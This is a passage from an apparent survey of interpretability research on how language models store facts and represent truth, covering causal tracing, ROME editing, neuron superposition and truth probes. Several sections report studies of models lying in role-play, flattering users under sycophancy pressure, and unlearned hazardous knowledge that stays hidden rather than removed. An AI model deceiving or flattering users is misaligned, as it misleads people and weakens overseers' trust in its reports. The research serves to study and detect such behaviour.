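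The subject's information becomes much richer before it moves. The researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and checked how many of the top 50, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial embeddings scored only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the enrichment happens inside the network. Switching off parts of the early layers showed that the MLPs were its main source. For "Iron Man", the enriched vector yielded "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

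In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched subject representation and write the requested attribute to the final position. Geva and colleagues saw this in about 70% of predictions. The heads often stored the subject-to-attribute mapping in their own parameters, so some of what a model stores about Beats Music is outside the MLP layers.

The word lists also show how loose the enrichment is. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list for GPT-2's vector included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model can still complete the sentence correctly if a later head selects the right item. The vector is closer to a set of associations than to a list of things the model takes to be true.

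A team at Google DeepMind examined a narrower case, which of three sports an athlete plays, in much more detail. They used the names of 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B, an open model, gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. A first name or surname alone rarely identifies the sport, so the model has to combine them. Its first two layers bring the parts of the name together at the name's last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert them into a representation from which a linear rule can extract the sport, and a single attention head in layer 16 does most of this extraction.

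The team tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. They built a three-way linear probe from the weights of that head and the output matrix, without fitting it to any examples. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with the probe reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the attention heads from layer 2 onwards and the text before the name as well. The simplified circuit reached 94% if it kept enough MLP layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6.

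The lookup hardly depended on context, which matters for the question of belief. Using a procedure in its weights, the model retrieved the sport from the name alone, though nothing in the prompt suggested that sport was relevant. This looks more like a stored association than an answer constructed to suit a question.

The relation can also contribute to the answer independently of the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads whose attention to the relation contributes at least ten times as much to the output as their attention to the subject. On "Paris is in", such a head would raise the scores of many countries. Replacing the outputs of the top few of these heads with their outputs for other subjects did not reduce performance on average, which confirms that they make little use of the subject. These heads explain why a model's other top predictions are often wrong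 answers of the right type, such as "Germany". (Preliminary results suggest that the separation between relation and subject is less clean in larger models.) A correct answer may therefore be a sum of partial contributions, with no single component connecting the subject to the attribute.

### Tracing and rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change it there. To find it, they used causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model processes "Paris is in" normally and might give "France" a probability of 0.80. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embedding of "Paris", and the probability might drop to 0.10. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation, at one position and layer, to its value from the first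 run. If the probability rises to 0.45, that activation has an effect of 0.35.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, restoring activations at the subject's last token had a strong effect in the middle layers, much of it through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the middle MLP layers store factual associations. They built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single matrix in one of these layers.

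The matrix is W_out, which turns neuron activations into an addition to the stream. Let W be this matrix, arranged to multiply column vectors, and let k be the column of neuron activations that the model computes at "Paris". Before the edit, the layer outputs Wk, which helps to produce "France". The edit is meant to change this output to v, which ROME finds by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Italy".

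The edit has to be some matrix Δ, added to W, that satisfies (W + Δ)k = v. Writing r = v − Wk for the required change in the output, this becomes Δk = r. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the simplest choice is the smallest one. The length of Δk is at most the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the length of k, so Δ must have a size of at least |r| / |k|. The matrix r kᵀ / (kᵀk) has exactly this size, and multiplying it by k gives r. The smallest edit is therefore

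W' = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single piece of the form u vᵀ described earlier. It reads along k and writes along r.

The same formula gives the effect on everything else the layer stores. For any other key q, the output changes by

W'q − Wq = r (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

If both keys have length 1, then kᵀk is 1 and kᵀq is the cosine of the angle between them. If that cosine is 0.6, the edit moves the output for q 0.6 times as far as the output for k, in the same direction, and if the keys are at right angles, the output for q doesn't change.

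For example, suppose the layer's output has two numbers, a score for France and a score for Italy. The key for Paris is (1, 0) and the key for Lyon is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Both keys currently produce (5, 0). We edit Paris to produce (0, 5), so r is (−5, 5).

| City | Output before | Change | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | (5, 0) | (−5, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Lyon | (5, 0) | (−3, 3) | (2, 3) |

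The layer now places Lyon in Italy too, although the edit wasn't meant to change Lyon. If the cosine between the keys had been 0.4, Lyon would have ended up at (3, 2) and stayed in France. Changing one fact can therefore change others, depending on how much their keys overlap, whether or not the facts are logically connected.

ROME reduces this side effect by taking into account which keys are common in ordinary text. It estimates a matrix C from a large sample of keys and replaces kᵀ / (kᵀk) in the edit with kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This minimises the average squared disturbance across the sample instead of the size of the edit, so it disturbs common keys less but can disturb rare ones more. In the two-dimensional example, one could protect Lyon completely by reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to Lyon's key. The edit would then have to be 1.25 times as large to move Paris by the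 full amount, and a key at (0.6, −0.8) would move 1.2 times as far as Paris, compared with 0.6 times under the simple edit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, report that a successor method, MEMIT, extended direct editing to tens of thousands of facts, though repeated or batched edits easily affect answers they were not meant to change. Behavioural tests are needed to settle whether an edit also changes the answers that logically should change.

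### Does a fact have a location?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. If it does, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing the tracing effect for many facts at different layers of GPT-J with how well edits to the same facts worked at those layers.

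They found essentially no such relationship. The choice of layer strongly affected whether an edit succeeded, but once they knew the layer, the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing to their ability to predict success. A fact whose tracing effect peaked at a different layer was just as easy to change. The result held for ROME, MEMIT and ordinary finetuning of a few layers. They also tried several other definitions of a successful edit, including erasing a fact, and only one showed even a weak link with tracing.

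Every layer adds to the same stream, so an edit can outweigh the original source of "France" without changing it. If layer 5 contributes four points to "France", an edit at layer 10 that subtracts four points from "France" and adds six to "Italy" will change the answer, even though the weights in layer 5 stay the same. Tracing, meanwhile, doesn't show where a fact is stored, because restoring the stream at layer 15 restores everything the first 14 layers have written there. A strong effect shows that the information is present at that point, but not which weights supplied it. Geva and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their study of recall between tracing, which tests where information is, and their own method, which tests where it travels.

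A model trained to forget a fact can stop giving the answer while most of what produced it remains in the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The claim that a fact "sits in layer 17" is ambiguous. It may mean that the activations carry the fact at layer 17, that the weights there add it, or that changing those weights changes the answer. Hase and colleagues showed that finding a fact in a layer's activations does not establish that changing that layer's weights will change the answer. For someone looking for a standing belief, whether the weights add the fact matters most, and it is the hardest of the three to show.

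### How many facts fit

Another way to study storage is to build it by hand. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (July 2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why trained language models store facts at close to the highest rate that information theory allows. They treat a set of facts as a table that assigns a value to each key. Specifying one of a million possible values takes about 20 bits, so a table of a million such facts takes about 20 million bits. If each parameter holds, say, two bits, a model needs at least ten million parameters to be able to store any possible table of that size.

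The simplest memory of this kind, a Hebbian memory, adds up one rank-one piece per fact:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Reading it with the key for Paris returns the value for France, plus every other stored value scaled by how much its key overlaps with the key for Paris. Garcia and colleagues call these two parts signal and cross-talk. Suppose the keys for Berlin and Hamburg each have a cosine of 0.6 with the key for Paris, and "Germany" is stored under each. Reading with the key for Paris then gives 1 for France and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for Germany, which is the wrong answer. The same arithmetic moved Lyon to Italy in the earlier example.

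An MLP can do better because it isn't linear. Garcia and colleagues use a layer in which each neuron multiplies two different readings of the input, as the gated layers in most current models also do in a modified form. The effect is roughly to square the overlaps. The German total becomes 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, and France wins. The lead of the right answer over its closest rival is the margin. For F facts, m neurons and d dimensions, with keys and values spread evenly in all directions, the team prove that the smallest margin is at least

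1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

for some constant C. The number of parameters is proportional to m times d, so the number of facts that fit grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, which is the best possible rate. The best previous construction needed between 10 and 104 times as many parameters for the same number of facts.

A positive margin was not enough inside a transformer. The researchers trained an attention-only block on a task that required finding one key among irrelevant tokens, froze it, and then inserted an MLP that stored the facts. Accuracy stayed poor even after the MLP had every fact right, and caught up only when the margins were well above zero. The attention heads were passing the MLP a slightly wrong version of each key, and when the margin is small, that error can change the answer.

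In the same setting, the team edited facts by replacing the whole MLP with one that stored a new table. This was almost perfectly accurate, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they had to change 10% of the facts. The result is a proof of concept in transformers built for the purpose. The MLP layers of an ordinary language model also handle grammar and topic, so replacing one would remove those functions too.

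The construction also counts against the idea of one neuron per fact, since Garcia and colleagues note that models of storage based on individual neurons waste capacity. It is weaker evidence about whether trained models use this arrangement, because it shows that the known capacity is possible, and a pretrained model's weights could reach that capacity in some other way.

### Taking the weights apart

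Researchers can look for facts directly in the weights using parameter decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces. If a model stored Paris as a separate item, one might hope to find a piece that responds to "Paris" and produces "France".

One difficulty is that there is no single correct way to split a matrix into pieces. For example, the two-dimensional matrix that leaves every vector unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that copies the component along (0.6, 0.8) and a piece that copies the component along (0.8, −0.6). If one of these four directions means "in France" and the others mean nothing, we can't tell which one from the matrix alone, so any method needs some further reason to prefer one split.

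Bushnaq and colleagues rely on their deletion tests for this. The resulting pieces do not line up with the network's usual units. In attention layers, a single piece often spanned several heads, and two pieces together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers traced in most detail how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. These are real mechanisms recovered from weights, but they handle grammar and formatting in a very small model.

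Cao and colleagues use activations to constrain how they split up the weights. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, learns the features and the pieces of the weights together, and a piece is active only when the feature linked to it is. They tested it on an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. On the Gemma matrix, the average overlap between the tokens that activated two different pieces was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for the older method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which found many near-duplicates.

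Cao and colleagues also checked their weight pieces against a mechanism that researchers already understood. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Cao and colleagues recovered pieces for each of these steps without using the known answer in training, and could see which pieces wrote information that later pieces read.

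They worked at a larger scale, but they left out the deletion tests that Bushnaq and colleagues build into training, because the tests had mixed or negative effects on their results. Those tests are the main assurance that the pieces a decomposition ignores on a given input don't affect the output. Also, the procedure that copies "Mary" works on whatever names appear in the prompt, so recovering it doesn't show how the weights store a fact that is absent from the prompt.

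### Neurons and the dispute over superposition

Several groups have gone back to studying the neurons themselves. For some years most researchers had considered neurons hard to interpret and had instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions using MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar claim about interpretability.

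*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), the study most relevant to facts, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its contribution has a more constant meaning than its list of triggers suggests. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it helps produce "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

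They then switched off or altered neurons to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. Usually it took many neurons, because models recall a fact through several paths. But the neurons on these paths generally stood for concepts related to the fact. On this evidence, "Paris is in France" is probably not a single entry, nor is it an unreadable pattern smeared across the layer. It is more likely to consist of contributions from neurons for things like French cities, capitals and Europe, which together make "France" the winner. (The particular neurons here are a guess, made for illustration.)

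That would also explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons without giving each neuron several unrelated jobs. There are about 75 million ways to choose five neurons out of a hundred, so combinations of meaningful neurons could distinguish a great many subjects. Two French cities would still share many neurons, so their keys would have high cosine similarity and an edit to one would also affect the other. But the overlap would be less arbitrary than if unrelated facts shared neurons.

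Researchers now openly dispute how arbitrary the packing is. The case for superposition in neurons rested partly on small networks built to study it and partly on neurons in real models that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 a widely read article on the image model InceptionV1 described a car feature that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs and to be stored there for later use. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that year could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

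In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the car circuit and start the OpenAI project. His main objection to the car example is that no later neuron reads the supposed hidden combination. He also reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This suggests that a shortage of neurons was not the cause of the earlier difficulty.

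Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs actually have one job that grew. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

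*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides firmer measurements for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that each had unrelated roles.

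The low number of important neurons does not fully hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A full account of how the largest model produces one token would have to cover all of these neurons, even if each were easy to describe.

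The two sides also use different standards. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for saying that a unit has one meaning, including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first of these and arguably passes the second. Even if nearly all neurons had a single meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors does not expect it in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors, a co-author of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper, also points out that their decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were badly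 overcrowded, one would expect more pieces than neurons.

Superposition mainly in the residual stream fits the evidence better than superposition everywhere or nowhere. Cammarata's examples weaken the old case that concepts are packed arbitrarily into neurons, but the residual stream still has too few dimensions to give each concept its own. For stored facts, this means the neurons may be fairly readable while the vector that reaches them and the vector they help build still mix many concepts.

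### Storage without belief

What researchers find inside a model meets some of the representationalist's requirements for belief. The weights contain a mechanism that retrieves an athlete's sport whenever the name appears, later components use the result, and intervening on either changes the answer. A dispositionalist can also cite this mechanism as the basis of a stable tendency to answer in a certain way.

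This machinery can also store falsehoods, however. Garcia and colleagues define capacity by the ability to store every possible table of facts, including tables that put every city in the wrong country. After the edit worked out above, the layer retrieves "Italy" for Paris the same way it used to retrieve "France". A model presumably also needs to retrieve "Baker Street" for Sherlock Holmes, and nothing found so far in the recall circuit distinguishes what is true in a story from what is true in the real world.

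The stored association also runs in only one direction. A matrix that maps the key for Paris to the value for France need not map a key for France to anything connected with Paris. Someone who believes that Paris is in France can usually use that belief when asked about either place and draw conclusions from it, whereas a key-value memory supplies one answer to one kind of input. If the model can also name a French city, or say which currency Parisians used before the euro, something else in the weights must make that possible.

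## Reading truth from activations

Finding where a model stores a fact does not show whether the model treats it as true. Since 2022, researchers have looked in the activations for a separate sign that distinguishes true from false statements on any subject. Such a sign would be a candidate for an occurrent belief. It could also help people catch a model stating something it represents as false.

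### The first truth probes

In a 2023 paper, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran 6,084 statements on six subjects through OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. The statements were simple claims such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They took an activation vector for each statement from one layer and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict from the vector whether the statement was true. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about, say, animals. The probes still classified most statements correctly.

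Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) takes pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" and looks for a probe whose two readings, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like the probabilities of opposite claims. It does this by minimising

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises readings that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula uses no information about which statements are true, yet the resulting probes were often more than 80% accurate. They did slightly better than the models' own answers. However, accuracy was only 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the study that, like current chatbots, predicts each token from the text before it.

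In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods for LLaMA-30B, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on sentences containing "not". Probes of the first kind, trained on other subjects, classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. When the researchers added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

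CCS did no better. A CCS probe that gets every pair backwards has the same loss as one that gets every pair right, so its accuracy is by convention at least 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored between 50% and 57%, although their loss was close to zero. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, even though about half of each group were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which gives outputs near 1 and 0 for every pair and therefore a very low loss. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the two groups of activations separately, but this did not work on these sentences.

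Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that an accurate probe would necessarily reveal what a model believes. They imagine a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster does very well by reversing every tip. A probe is likewise trained to match the researchers' labels, so if a model consistently represented some false claims as true, the probe could learn to correct the error instead of reporting it.

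### Why "not" reverses a probe's readings

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 37% suggests that the probe had learned something that tends to give the wrong answer on negated sentences. Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, but that probes trained on both kinds of statement about one topic work on other topics. They did not establish why.

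Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They first subtract the average activation for each topic. What remains for a given statement is approximately

a = t(g + p q)

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The vector q points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. To keep the algebra short, suppose g and q are at right angles.

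Now train a probe only on affirmative statements, where p = 1. The true ones average g + q and the false ones −(g + q), so the direction that separates them is g + q. The probe scores a statement by taking the dot product with this direction:

a · (g + q) = t(g + p q) · (g + q) = t(|g|² + p|q|²)

The cross terms vanish because g and q are at right angles. An affirmative statement scores t(|g|² + |q|²), which always has the right sign. A negated statement scores t(|g|² − |q|²), which has the right sign only if g is longer than q. The table gives the scores for |g|² = 1 and |q|² = 4, and for |g|² = 4 and |q|² = 1.

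| Statement | Truth | Score if q is longer | Score if g is longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | true | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 3 | −3 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements in both cases, so its accuracy on them doesn't predict its accuracy on statements with "not". If g and q were equally long, every negated statement would score 0, whether true or false. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because q cancels out of the averages and leaves g. The score is then t|g|², which has the right sign for all four sentences. This explains what Marks and Tegmark found.

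The product of t and p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Italy. So q tracks whether the city is in the country, whatever the sentence claims. A key-value memory could supply that association. Only g tracks whether the whole sentence is true, which makes it the better candidate for a belief.

Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on about 45,000 statements, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. On topics left out of the fitting, g classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while q classified affirmative statements correctly but misclassified almost all negated ones. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" did not reveal a third important direction. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B. True and false comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along g alone, as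 if p were zero.

They also built a lie detector from g and tested it on 26 role-playing scenarios. In one, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Each scenario also had a version that gave the model no reason to lie. The detector classified 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS. Its accuracy fell to 75% on statements with "and" or "or", which were not in its training data.

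Layer 12 is an unusual layer to probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with between two and nine billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every pair the wrong way round.

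In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. These shares are proportional to |q|² and |g|² in the formula above. Their ratio is close to the 4 to 1 of the worked example, so the formula predicts this reversal. At layer 12, the two shares were about equal. By the middle layers, the general direction explained the larger share, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

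So this model seems to represent the association between Paris and France first, and the claim made by the whole sentence several layers later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 reflects a transition in the model's processing. The recovery may not occur in every model, because Levinstein and Herrmann got scores below 50% in the last few layers of LLaMA-30B. But they used nonlinear probes and read activations at the last word instead of the final full stop, so the results are not directly comparable.

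### Harder questions and other kinds of truth

Poulis and colleagues tested whether a probe for truth keeps working as questions get harder, a demand related to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. Six of their nine tasks concern cities. The simplest of these uses single statements, and the harder ones use sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The other three tasks are arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations.

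At layer 25, a probe trained on single statements transferred well to negated statements and to pairs joined by "and". It also transferred well to counting over two cities, which a model can solve by checking both without keeping a count. Transfer was poor beyond these cases. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the activations contained much information about the right answer, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

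A probe may read the hardest sums poorly because the model represents their truth differently, or because the model has not worked out the answer by the time it reaches the full stop. In the second case, the model has no belief about the answer for the probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their harder statements are also longer, which may affect the readings.

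Asking for a judgement also changed the direction. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple statement about a city, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Asking also improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple statements about cities without a question, but reached 0.96 with one. One possible explanation is that the model evaluates a claim more fully when it has to give a verdict. That would fit the view that its weights hold a capacity to form beliefs when prompted, but it makes it harder to describe the reading for a plain statement as the model's settled opinion.

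Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They collected five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

A probe trained on facts about water and cities also gives a high score to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which makes it harder to call the probe's reading a belief. But people also call that sentence true, leaving "in the story" unspoken. The result shows that the probe does not separate truth in fiction from truth about the world, but it doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish them. In fact, Ying and colleagues also found directions that separated true from false statements within fiction and were nearly useless elsewhere.

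The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. To test the second kind, they asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

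In the second test, true statements counted as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked what the user had asked for would have scored close to 1. The score of 0.55 shows that the probes were not simply tracking either one. The first test is harder to interpret, because the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about a mathematical question. In some cases, that opinion may have changed the model's belief rather than caused it to lie, and a probe for belief should then give the new answer a high score.

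Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical judgements) detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models before this training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 respectively after it. Ying and colleagues suggest that assistant training moves the representation of sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why assistants flatter more.

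A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. That result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can also succeed by combining separate directions. Suppose a model represented the truth of statements about cities along a vector g₁ and the truth of sums along a perpendicular vector g₂. A probe along g₁ + g₂ would score cities as t|g₁|² and sums as t|g₂|², where t is the statement's truth value, and would classify both perfectly.

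The evidence of sharing is better for the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained on one kind would score 0 on the others if their directions were at right angles. That sort of transfer mostly fails for sycophancy, so its general direction could well be a sum of this kind, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise. Overall, they think broad and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model, along with intermediate ones that work only for some subjects.

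They could also predict from geometry how well a probe would transfer. The ordinary cosine between the directions of two probes was a mediocre guide, explaining 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). A modified cosine explained 98%. For probes a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which records how much they vary along each direction. Take a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they seem to disagree. But suppose that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and only 1 along the second. The modified cosine is then (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92, because the two probes differ only along a coordinate that hardly varies.

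The 98% figure is less surprising because this formula calculates the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right there, so any probe whose readings closely follow it must be mostly right too. The measure is still useful because it shows that two directions can look very different yet work in almost the same way. This matters for earlier studies that took near-right angles between probes as evidence that models represent truth in separate ways.

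### Can a random network pass the test?

Probes can find apparent structure in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this resembles a problem in a 2009 study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their software reported that regions of its brain responded to the emotions in the photographs. The software had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to come out positive by chance.

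Its main remedy is a test against such networks. Researchers keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones, train the same kind of probe and record its score. They repeat this B times and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the real score) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

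The paper applied this test to BERT, an early language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did statistically distinguishably better than probes on the 100 random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. The paper also tested whether Pythia-160M, a small model, represents where places are. A linear probe on the initial embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and their advantage over random layers was clear by the last layers.

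A random network gives each word its own vector, and averaging these vectors over a review preserves much of the information about which words the review contains. A probe can then learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The network only passes on the words in a form the probe can use, without computing whether the review is positive.

Truth is harder to read off the words than sentiment is. Suppose a probe gave each word a fixed score and called a sentence true if its total exceeded some threshold. It would have to put "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" above the threshold, and "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" below it. But the two true sentences together contain exactly the same words as the two false ones, so the combined score of each pair is the same, and the probe cannot classify all four correctly. Layers with random weights might mix the words in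 ways that help a probe memorise particular combinations, but they contain no information about where a new city is. If a probe succeeds on cities left out of the fitting, that is therefore good evidence that the activations reflect something learned in training.

This protection depends on the dataset. The wording of some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, such as "Rome is the name of a country", could itself suggest the answer. Ying and colleagues used another language model to write most of their examples and acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle cues. Researchers can check for such cues with a classifier given only the text.

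*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used several controls when training probes to separate coherent statements from incoherent ones in 35 places, from the initial embeddings up through the layers. The statements came in families of five, and each family stayed entirely in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising statements related to those it was trained on. The length and wording of a statement barely predicted whether it was coherent. Chance accuracy was 0.50, the number of tokens gave an accuracy of 0.54, and classifiers based on words and on groups of letters scored 0.49 and 0.52.

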